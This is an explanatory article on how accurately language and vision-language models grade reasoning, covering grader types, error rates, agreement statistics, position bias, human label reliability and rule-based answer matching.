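# How accurately language and vision-language models grade reasoning, and where they fail

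## What a model-based grader does

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare AI models. The model that answers the questions is the solver, and whatever decides whether each response is right is the grader. The grader can be a person or a short program that compares the response with a stored answer. Since about 2023, it has also become common to use a second language model (a system trained on large amounts of text that writes text in reply to instructions), which reads the question and the response and returns a verdict. This kind of grader is usually called an LLM (large language model) judge. If the model takes images as well as text, it is a vision-language model, and the grader is called a VLM judge.

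Model-based graders appeal to researchers largely because there are often too many responses for people to read. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models to find hard cases for testing graders. A simple program can check that many if the responses are predictable, so researchers commonly instruct the solver to end with a set phrase such as "The answer is". Code then compares whatever follows with the reference answer, the answer listed as correct in the benchmark. But solvers don't always use the phrase, and a right answer can be written in many ways. Liu and colleagues complain that such matching rules need rewriting for each new task and still fail when the code extracts the wrong piece of text.

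Training adds to the demand for grading. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and each update makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A grader can provide the scores, in which case it has to run throughout training.

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares code, model and human graders. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Model graders can handle free-form output, but they cost more than code, can return different verdicts on the same input, and need calibration against human graders. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

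The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared chat assistants on open-ended requests, which have no reference answer, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Because it measured which of two replies people preferred, that result did not settle whether a model can tell a right solution from a wrong one. Model-based grading has since spread to questions that require this judgment. One prominent example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions with short, fixed answers. Its creators, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how they used o3-mini, a small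 OpenAI reasoning model, to decide which responses are correct.

### One response, six graders

Graders differ in their inputs and outputs, and a small example shows why this matters. A chart shows two bars, of height 40 and 25. The question asks for the difference between them, and the reference answer is 15. A solver reads the bars as 45 and 30, subtracts, and answers 15. Its final answer is right even though its first step is wrong, because it misread both bars by the same amount and the errors cancel.

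| Grader | What goes in | What comes out | Can it detect the misreading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Response, reference answer | Match or no match | No |
| LLM judge with a reference | Question, response, reference answer | Correct or incorrect | No |
| LLM judge without a reference | Question, response | Correct or incorrect | No |
| Step marker, text only | Question, solution split into steps | A verdict on each step | No |
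| Pairwise judge, text only | Question, two responses | The better one, or a tie | No |
| VLM judge with the image | Any of the above, plus the chart | Any of the above | Yes, if its task covers the reasoning |

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer, normalises it (so that "15.0" matches "15") and compares it with the reference. Here it finds 15 and passes the response. It ignores the steps, so it would pass any response that reaches 15, even by guessing. Its typical mistake is to reject a right answer because of how it is written. A checker without a rule for number words rejects "fifteen units". One that takes the last number in the text rejects "15, because that is 45 minus 30", because it compares 30 with 15.

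An LLM judge with a reference answer avoids most of these problems of form. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) defines the task as a function that takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate response and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Liu and colleagues add a third label, "invalid", for faulty questions and for responses that break off midway, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. Under the prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, the judge only has to extract the final answer, explain whether it differs meaningfully from the reference, and finish with yes or no. It must not attempt the problem or argue for any other answer. The figures 45 and 30 are therefore in the judge's input, but a judge that follows its instructions disregards them.

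The judge must still decide how close an answer has to be to count as a match. If the solver had estimated the bar heights from the axis and answered 14.8, some judges would accept the answer and others would reject it. Scale AI warns on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page, which accompanies a public leaderboard, that changing the judge model or its prompt can change verdicts on whether an answer is precise enough, and encourages anyone who reports a score to document both. Zhao and colleagues give the example of answering 1 + 3.14 when the reference is 1 + π. This is wrong if the problem calls for exact computation, but an applied problem may expect the rounded value.

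Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out for itself what is right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a prompt of this kind, which gives the judge the question and the response and requires a single 0 or 1 with no justification. On the chart question, a text-only judge can confirm that 45 − 30 = 15, but it can't check those numbers against the chart. Suppose a second solver misreads only the taller bar and answers 45 − 25 = 20. Either of the two graders that hold the reference should reject this wrong answer at once, but the judge without a reference has no basis for rejecting it because the subtraction is correct.

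A judge can make mistakes by following the reasoning in the response it is grading, even when the text contains everything it needs. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each with two candidate answers shown in both orders. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and supplying a reference answer reduced it to 3. In one example, GPT-4 solved an elementary problem when given it separately but misjudged it when the candidate answers were in view. The model is long out of date and the sample is tiny, but the example shows that a model that can solve a problem may still grade it incorrectly.

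A step marker grades each step of a solution separately. In the chart response, step one states that the bars are 45 and 30, and step two subtracts. Step one is a visual premise, a claim about what the image shows on which later steps depend. A text-only marker cannot tell that this premise is false, so it can do no better than pass both steps. A marker that also sees the chart can fault step one. Step two is a valid subtraction from false numbers, so the marking guide must specify whether an inherited error counts. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning about images, gives the model under test the image, the question and the whole chain of reasoning. The model must choose "Error Present" or "No Error" and then name the type of error.

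The pairwise judge instead decides which of two responses is better. Suppose it compares the original response with one that reads the chart correctly, 40 − 25 = 15. Both reach 15 and both subtract correctly, so a judge without the image has no sound basis for choosing between them, even with the reference, and should declare a tie. In practice, irrelevant features such as the order of presentation can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders, it was consistent 65% of the time. Their remedy was to count a win only if the same answer won in both orders. If the final answer decides, the original response beats the one that answered 20, even though the solver that answered 20 read one bar correctly and the original solver read neither correctly. A win also doesn't establish that the winner is correct, since both responses may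 be wrong.

The last row of the table needs the most care because "VLM judge" describes the model but not its inputs. In *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for research agents that work with images and text, the judge is a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, but its listed inputs are the question, the reference answer, a checklist and the response, with no image. The judge prompt for Humanity's Last Exam also takes only text, although around 14% of the questions require an image. Text is enough for checking whether an answer matches the reference, but a judge that can't see the chart can't check how the solver read it.

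Some judges receive the image and are told to use it. With the prompt printed in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), the judge sees the chart, the question and the step-by-step rationale, and gives a score from 1 to 5 based only on whether each step rests on an identifiable element of the chart. It must ignore whether the final answer is correct, and a number with no visible source should score low "even if the number happens to be right". In the example, no bar stands at 45 or 30, so this judge should give the response a low score, while the first two graders in the table should pass it. All three would be working as intended. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) reports that solvers often retain a false visual statement in their own reasoning even with the image available, which gives some reason to doubt that a judge given the image really checks the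 text against it.

### Grading the answer and grading the reasoning

Those graders disagree because they are doing two different tasks that are described in the same terms. Grading the answer means deciding whether the final result is right, while grading the reasoning means deciding whether the steps support that result. The chart response reaches the right result, but its steps don't support it.

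Text-only mathematics also has many cases like this one, where two equal misreadings cancel out. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people read solutions by a small model trained with rewards only for final answers, and sorted the ways it reached right answers through unsound work. In 15 cases the error dropped out before the end, as when the solver finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but the question asks only for the absolute value. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as "simplifying" 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. Larger models also make these errors: on 32 questions, 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini rested on faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues had picked those questions because every right answer the small model gave to them was unsound, so the figures show that the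 fault persists in stronger models, but they are little guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. The solver that answered 20 made one reading error, but its plan was right and it carried the plan out correctly. Answer grading gives it the same score as a solver with no plan at all. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a benchmark that scores the steps of reasoning about images, reports that sound reasoning with a wrong answer is more common than fully perfect reasoning, and that the wrong answer typically comes from a failure to extract the visual data.

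Evaluators don't always grade the reasoning, mostly because of cost and stability. Liu and colleagues (2025) gave these reasons for the rare use of step-level graders, and added that such graders had not shown a substantial advantage in reinforcement learning either. Later that year, Mang and colleagues did report gains from a reward that scored the whole solution against a rubric. For many purposes, people also care only about the answer. But a score for answers can mislead readers who take it as evidence about reasoning.

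### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader that returns right or wrong can err in two ways. It can pass something wrong, which is a false acceptance, or fail something right, which is a false rejection. The judge that passed 45 − 25 = 20 committed a false acceptance. The checker that could not parse "fifteen units" committed a false rejection. Each has its own rate, with its own denominator:

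- false acceptance rate = wrong answers that the grader passed ÷ all wrong answers
- false rejection rate = right answers that the grader failed ÷ all right answers

Both depend on what the grader is supposed to grade. Passing the original chart response is correct if the task is to grade the answer, but it is a false acceptance if the task is to grade the reasoning.

A grader's measured error rates can change a lot depending on whether a solution needs sound reasoning, or only the right answer, to count as right. Suppose a grader processes 100 responses, of which 60 have the right answer and 40 the wrong one. It fails 6 of the 60 and passes 8 of the 40, so its false rejection rate is 10% and its false acceptance rate is 20%. Suppose also that 15 of the 60 reached the right answer by bad reasoning, as in the chart example, and that the grader passed all 15. If a solution counts as right only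 when its reasoning is also sound, there are 45 right solutions and 55 wrong ones. With the same verdicts, the grader has now failed 6 of the 45 and passed 23 of the 55, so its false rejection rate is about 13% and its false acceptance rate about 42%.

Measuring how often a grader misses errors and how often it rejects sound work requires both faulty and sound chains of reasoning. The first release of *MMErroR* contains only faulty chains, so a model that always replied "Error Present" would never miss an error, and the data would not show that it also rejects sound work. *MMErroR* therefore presents this task as a stress test of sensitivity to errors and does not cover mixed sets of sound and faulty chains.

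Papers more often use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but they differ on which class is positive. In answer grading, the positive case is normally a correct answer, so Liu and colleagues call the rejection of a right answer a false negative. In step marking, the positive case is often an error, because errors are what the marker is trying to detect. A false positive is then a sound step that the marker flagged, which is a false rejection. Mang and colleagues use "false positive" for a solution that reaches the right answer through an unsound process, as does the Humanity's Last Exam guidance for question writers. In that sense, the chart response is a false positive even before it is graded. Precision, recall and the F1 score that combines them all depend on which class is treated as positive, so two papers can report the same statistic but be calculating it for opposite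 classes.

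## How grader accuracy is measured against human labels

Measuring a grader's false acceptance or false rejection rate requires knowing which answers are correct. In most studies, people label a sample of responses, and researchers compare the grader's verdicts with those labels. The result depends on the sample, the statistic reported and how reliable the labels are.

### From a sample of responses to a table of verdicts

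A simple random sample may contain very few responses from some solvers or question types, so researchers often stratify the sample by dividing the responses into groups and drawing from each. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, used a stratified sample of 320 responses that covered different models, tasks, domains and types of challenge. If a study oversamples rare groups, researchers have to weight each group by its share of the full set to estimate the grader's accuracy on that set.

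People then label the sample. They should use the same criteria as the grader, because otherwise a disagreement may only reflect different instructions. They also shouldn't see the grader's verdicts, which could sway them. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about text in images, had PhD students label 286 responses using the same criteria as the judge, GPT-4o, without seeing its verdicts. More than one person should label at least part of the sample, since a single set of labels gives no indication of where it is wrong. In the chatbot study, a second expert independently labelled 100 of the 320 responses.

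Papers handle disagreement between labellers in different ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which studies models that agree with users when they shouldn't, takes the majority of three labels. For *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, two experts discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2026), which tests judges on pairs of responses that contain text and images, drops many of the contested pairs. For the tasks that involve generating images, three people rated each pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers removed a pair if the ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was close to the middle of the scale, or if the majority vote was a tie.

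Dropping contested items raises both the grader's measured accuracy and the measured agreement among annotators. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the grader matched the majority on 93% of the responses on which all three people agreed, but on only 22 of the 28 (79%) on which they split two to one. Hu and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 95.6% of pairs, but only after a filter had removed about half of the original pairs, including those with the widest disagreement.

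The grader then grades the same responses, with the same model, prompt and inputs that will be used in practice. If researchers adjust the grader after seeing where it disagrees with the labels, they need fresh labels for the final measurement, because they have fitted the grader to the old ones.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of human raters gives a table with four cells. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the judge and the raters both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, so they agreed on 88.3%. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the raters accepted, and accepted 0.9% that the raters rejected. Nearly all the judge's errors were therefore false rejections. Some of the wrongly rejected answers fitted the facts but left out detail.

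### Four statistics from one table

Suppose that a different grader marks 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels:

- accuracy = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers = (870 + 40) ÷ 1,000 = 91%

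This grader's overall accuracy of about 91% is misleading because 90% of the answers it graded are right, so a grader that accepted everything would score 90%. The grader is 97% accurate on right answers but only 40% accurate on wrong ones, which means it passes most of the answers it is meant to catch.

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight:

- balanced accuracy = ½ × (right answers accepted ÷ all right answers + wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers) = ½ × (870/900 + 40/100) = 68%

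A grader that accepts every answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The legal judge has a lower accuracy than the invented grader, 88% against 91%, but it rejects 97% of wrong answers and has a balanced accuracy of 91%. Choosing between them on accuracy alone would favor the invented grader, which accepts most wrong answers.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance would produce, p_e:

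- kappa = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

The term p_e is the agreement expected if the grader assigned its 930 acceptances and 70 rejections at random. An answer would then be right and accepted with probability 0.90 × 0.93, and wrong and rejected with probability 0.10 × 0.07, for a total of 0.844. Kappa is therefore (0.910 − 0.844) ÷ (1 − 0.844), or about 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

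The same raw agreement can correspond to a very different kappa. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked people and GPT-4o which of two answers was more informative. GPT-4o agreed with the human choice on 91 of 100 pairs, and kappa was 0.82. Chance agreement in a choice between two answers is usually close to 50%, so 91% agreement is far harder to reach by luck in this study than in the invented table.

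Macro F1 is calculated from a separate F1 score for each class. A class's F1 score is twice the number of answers the grader correctly assigned to it, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the grader's errors. The score is 2 × 870 ÷ (2 × 870 + 60 + 30), or 0.95, for right answers and 2 × 40 ÷ (2 × 40 + 60 + 30), or 0.47, for wrong answers.

- macro F1 = ½ × (F1 for right answers + F1 for wrong answers) = 0.71

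Only balanced accuracy stays the same when the share of right answers changes but the grader's two error rates don't. The next table shows this for the invented grader.

| Share of right answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 68% | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 91% | 68% | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 96% | 68% | 0.16 | 0.58 |

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using balanced accuracy to choose a judge. In one example, 83 of 1,000 responses violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses. Judge B catches only 47 but wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%. In a simulation of 100,000 such choices, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models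 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1 and 68% for accuracy. The simulated judges had error rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, a much wider spread than real candidates would have, so the size of the advantage may be different for real judges.

Collot and colleagues also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That holds for questions with settled answers. When the labels are debatable, kappa has a use they overlook, because it can also measure agreement between two people and so give a baseline for the judge. On one difficult distinction in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the two experts reached a kappa of only 0.54 with each other, so the judge's 0.52 with the first expert is better than it looks alone.

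Accuracy and kappa are comparable only if they cover the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies and found kappa 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. Most of the gap probably comes from the pairs that people called ties, which kappa includes and the raw figure leaves out. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but chance agreement in an evenly spread three-way choice is about one third, which would lower 84.9% only to a kappa of about 0.77.

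### How many labels are enough

Suppose that a grader agrees with the human label on 146 of 150 responses, or 97.3%. Another 150 responses would probably give a somewhat different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For rates close to 100%, a common choice is the Wilson interval. With n responses and an observed rate p, its two ends are

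- (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

If a grader matches human labels on 146 of 150 items, its true accuracy could be roughly 93% to 99%. Its error rate could then be 1% or 7%, which is a big difference when the grader is used to compare solvers whose scores are a few points apart.

The uncertainty is much greater for the rarer class. If 15 of the 150 answers were wrong and the grader rejected 12 of them, its accuracy on wrong answers is 80%, with an interval from 55% to 93%. Labelling more right answers would not narrow that interval. A study meant to measure false acceptance needs many wrong answers, even if the solver rarely produces them.

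*From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that its grader agreed with the human majority on 275 of 299 responses, or 92%, with an interval of 88% to 95%. Few validation studies report such an interval. The grader caught all 131 responses in which the human majority saw inappropriate agreement with the user. All 24 errors were on the other 168 responses, where its accuracy was 86%.

An interval of this kind accounts only for random sampling error. If all the responses come from one solver, it doesn't show how well the grader would handle another solver's mistakes. Collot and colleagues therefore want the labelled set to include responses from several models.

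### Why averages can hide wrong verdicts

Some studies compare average scores instead of individual verdicts. They average the human scores and the grader's scores for each solver, then report the correlation between the two averages across solvers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 for a grader of olympiad proofs across 14 solvers. When models sorted single proofs into four quality bands, the best one matched the human band only 54% of the time. The conditions weren't equal, because the first grader also had a reference solution and marking guidelines. But averaging alone can also produce a gap like this, because errors on individual proofs can cancel out.

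The invented grader from earlier accepts 96.7% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If a share x of a solver's answers is right, its expected score is 0.60 + 0.367x. Three solvers with true accuracies of 20%, 50% and 80% would therefore score about 67%, 78% and 89%. These scores rank the solvers correctly, and their correlation with true accuracy is 1. But nearly half of the verdicts on the weakest solver are wrong, and its score is more than three times its true accuracy. The correlation doesn't reflect these errors because it stays the same when a constant is added to every score or all the differences shrink in proportion.

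Correlation is a weak test even for individual scores. The judge in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* had a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' consensus but matched it exactly on only 66 of 100 items. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests 54 judges for both correlation and agreement. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 also had a kappa in line with the kappa between people, which averaged 0.80.

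Averaging also cancels errors in opposite directions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of traits such as deference in chatbot replies. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 on single replies and were substantially higher when the ratings were averaged over each chatbot's replies.

All this depends on the grader making the same kinds of error for every solver. If it is more lenient towards one solver's style, that solver moves up the ranking, and adding questions won't correct this. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. Agreement with the votes varied between judges but was low for all of them, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. It was low partly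 because the study excluded pairs that users had voted a tie but still let the judges declare ties, each of which counted as a disagreement.

Two of the judges nevertheless ranked the nine chatbots almost as the voters did, reversing only 2 of the 36 pairs. A third judge, GPT-6 Luna, reversed 15. Han and Kim had predicted that rankings would be accurate despite poor agreement on single verdicts, but their results did not support the prediction. Ranking accuracy therefore needs to be checked for each judge and each set of solvers.

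### Judging each pair in both orders

Researchers can detect position bias, an important error in pairwise judges, without any human labels. Position bias is a tendency to favour the response in a particular place, usually the first. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 for it by showing it the same two responses in both orders. If a judge picks whichever response comes first both times, it has contradicted itself, so at least one verdict is wrong.

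*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured this for four judges that had to choose between two summaries and could not call a tie. Verdicts flipped on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the lowest rate, and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest. A judge choosing at random would flip on half of the pairs. More recent models do better on Chatbot Arena replies. Han and Kim's five judges gave consistent verdicts on 78% to 89% of pairs, though the comparison is loose because these judges were allowed to call ties.

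A flip can also be random, since a judge may change its verdict when given the same input again. Han and Kim therefore judged 500 of the pairs two more times in each order. Norman and colleagues instead separate position bias from randomness by measuring how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 points away, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. A judge that flips often but equally in both directions would show no bias on this measure, so a study needs to report the flip rate too.

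Repeating a judgment without swapping the order of the responses can miss position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability above 0.95 when they judged the same items again, but both favored one position by more than 10 points.

Position matters most when the responses are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) uses texts that teachers ranked by how easy they are for students to understand, and finds that most of the inconsistency occurs in pairs ranked close together. A flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge. A consistent judge also isn't necessarily accurate. In Han and Kim's study, the most consistent judge, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the voters less often than two smaller models did.

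Researchers differ in how they count a judge's two verdicts when it compares the same pair of responses in both orders. Han and Kim record a tie if the judge's preference changes with the order. Hu and colleagues score each verdict separately, so a judge that always picks the first response scores 50%.

### How far the human labels can be trusted

The statistics so far assume that the human label is correct. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on research-level mathematics. Each problem's author normally grades the proofs, scoring overall progress from 0 to 3. For 18 problems, other mathematicians independently graded the same proofs, giving 144 pairs of scores. The two scores were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%, and kappa was 0.40. Because the 144 pairs come from only 18 problems, they carry less information than pairs from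 144 different problems would.

The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained faulty logic. The human standard is therefore weakest on the question a grader of reasoning has to answer. Schmitt and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because the second grader didn't know that a theorem cited in the proof exists and applies. They expect the problem's author to make this mistake less often. A model that matched the author's score only 56% of the time would be doing about as well as another mathematician.

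Labels can also be plainly wrong. Zou and colleagues report many errors in the human preferences of the benchmarks they used to test VLM judges. In one example, the picture clearly shows several tracks in the snow, but the annotators preferred the answer that there was only one. Zou and colleagues corrected the errors by hand, then used the corrected labels to evaluate their own judging method. They don't say how many labels they changed, so it's hard to know how much the corrections affected their results.

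Even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the figures for the rarer class. Suppose a perfect grader grades 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and 5% of the labels in each class are mistaken. Its measured accuracy is 95%. But the answers labelled wrong include 45 right answers along with 95 wrong ones. The grader accepts those 45, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 32% (45 of 140) when it is really zero. Researchers should reread the cases behind a high false acceptance rate before publishing it.

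In Han and Kim's study, three model judges from different companies all disagreed with the human voter on 15.8% of the pairs where all three picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made an unusual choice that any careful reader would reject. One vote per pair isn't enough to tell which.

Two groups of people can each rate consistently but want different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the difference, and a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. An agreement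 figure therefore means little without a description of who did the labelling.

### Labels made by construction

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making responses that they already know are correct or incorrect. They can plant errors in correct solutions and measure how often the grader wrongly accepts them. They can also rewrite correct answers in another form, such as 0.5 for 1/2, to measure how often the grader wrongly rejects them. Researchers can make as many of both kinds as they need.

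Researchers who plant a flaw also know what is wrong and where, so they can check the grader's reasons. *Tampered ML* (2026) asks models to choose between the design of a machine-learning study and a copy with a planted flaw. Models often chose correctly when the designs were shown in one order but not in the other. A second model, given a description of the flaw, then checked the explanations for the correct choices. Over 86% of the more capable models' explanations identified the flaw, yet these models still preferred the flawed design when the order changed. Ordinary preference labels could not have shown this, because they record which response is better but not why.

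Constructed test cases still need human checks. The original solution may already contain a mistake, a planted change may be harmless, and a rewritten answer may no longer mean the same thing. Researchers also choose how many faulty cases to include, which affects accuracy, kappa and macro F1.

The bigger problem is that planted errors may not resemble the ones solvers make. Schmitt and colleagues found that models' proofs typically contain a single unjustified assumption or false claim that makes the problem much easier, and that the model states it confidently, for instance as a "well-known result". Changing a digit in a line of algebra produces a different kind of error. A grader that catches nearly every planted error may still accept many of a solver's own mistakes, and measuring how many requires labels on real responses.

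## Matching a final answer to a reference answer

Grading against a reference answer takes three steps: extracting the solver's final answer, normalising it and comparing it with the reference. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write these steps as one formula:

- verdict = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

Here q is the question, r is the response and a is the reference answer. The function ε extracts an answer from the response by listing the candidates, scoring how well each one suits the question and keeping the one with the highest score. The function ψ normalises the extracted answer and the reference, then returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, ψ normalises by fixing small syntax errors, converting everything to one notation, simplifying the algebra and making the units consistent. The two results must then be identical. For answers in words, ψ measures how close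 the meanings are and compares the result with a threshold.

Each step can produce a wrong verdict. Suppose the reference is 1/2 and the solver writes, "I first got 0.25, but I forgot to double it, so the answer is 0.5." The grader will reject this correct answer if its code extracts the first number, or if it extracts 0.5 but can't convert decimals to fractions. If the comparison allows a difference of 5%, the grader will accept an incorrect answer of 0.52 from another solver.

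### What rule-based checkers get wrong

Extraction is hardest in the long responses that reasoning models write, because these contain intermediate results and false starts. Rule-based checkers usually search for the answer with a regular expression (a text pattern), which Chen and colleagues point out often can't tell which of several values is final. Under Liu and colleagues' marking rules, a response that starts with a wrong answer and later corrects it is correct, while one that abandons a right answer is incorrect, so code that stops at the first match gets both cases wrong.

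A checker may also receive a kind of answer its code doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues ran Math-Verify, an open-source library for comparing mathematical expressions, on about 6,000 responses of several kinds. It was 87% accurate on mathematics. On classification questions, where the answer is a label such as the topic of a text, its F1 score was zero, meaning it accepted no correct answers.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false rejections without human labels. Xin took about 3,000 reference answers from mathematics datasets, made up another 2,000, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection of a rewrite is an error. For example, some rewrites added a full stop, and others used a different command for the same fraction in LaTeX, the markup language in which models usually write formulas. Xin tested for false acceptance with rewrites that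 do change the meaning, such as changing a whole number by one. The audit used 43 kinds of rewriting and four checkers, and produced 307,420 verdicts.

Two of the checkers were settings of Math-Verify, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions. Another was a set of string-cleaning rules from the DeepSeek-Math project. The last was a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

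| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted, within the checker's scope | Equivalent answers accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String-cleaning rules | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

The figures of 53.8% to 95.2% score each checker only on the kinds of rewriting within its stated scope, although Xin reports the range as a difference on identical inputs. The last column scores every checker on all the rewrites, using the rejection rates that Xin lists separately for the kinds outside a checker's scope. On this measure, the string-cleaning rules no longer do better than the cascade.

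Those two checkers still fail in different ways. The string-cleaning rules always return a verdict, but they wrongly reject some rewrites. The cascade accepted every rewrite it processed, but its code failed on the other 12.7%. The difference matters for repairing the checker, but the solver loses credit either way if the evaluation program counts a missing verdict as a wrong answer.

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A score computed with this library is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the setting, which papers rarely do.

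Spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures within the scope of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, and for 74.1% in the plain setting. Both settings rejected a correctly written one half because a full stop or a line break followed it. These errors are easy to fix, and Xin argues that they matter more than the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, which Hugging Face had blamed in an earlier guide.

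But the 93.0% depends on the mix of tests. Half of the rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation, and the LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of them. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewrites of sets and intervals, but there were only 634 of these, so they added little to the total. On a benchmark with many set-valued answers, set notation would be just as serious a problem. Xin also notes that solvers don't produce all these variations equally often, so the audit can't show how many points solvers lose on a real benchmark.

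Some rejections happen because a checker is used for a job it isn't meant to do. When Xin put "The answer is" in front of right answers, three of the checkers accepted only 28% to 49% of them. Xin doesn't count these rejections as defects, because code that cleans up an answer need not also be able to find it in a sentence. But anyone who passes whole sentences to such code will get many false rejections.

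A loose comparison causes the opposite error. The cascade treats an answer x as equal to a reference a if

- |x − a| ≤ 0.0001 × |a|

For a reference of 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so 10,001 passes. Below 10,000 the permitted difference is smaller than 1, and the cascade rejected all 1,081 answers that were off by one. It accepted all 206 off-by-one answers when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its false acceptance rate over the whole test was 16%, which does not show this threshold. A relative tolerance is reasonable for measurements, but a question that asks for a count needs an exact match.

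### Training a model to compare answers

A language model can recognise that "one hundred" means 100, or that NaCl is sodium chloride, without a separate rule for each case. Large general models do this well but are expensive to run on millions of responses, so several groups have trained smaller models for this task alone.

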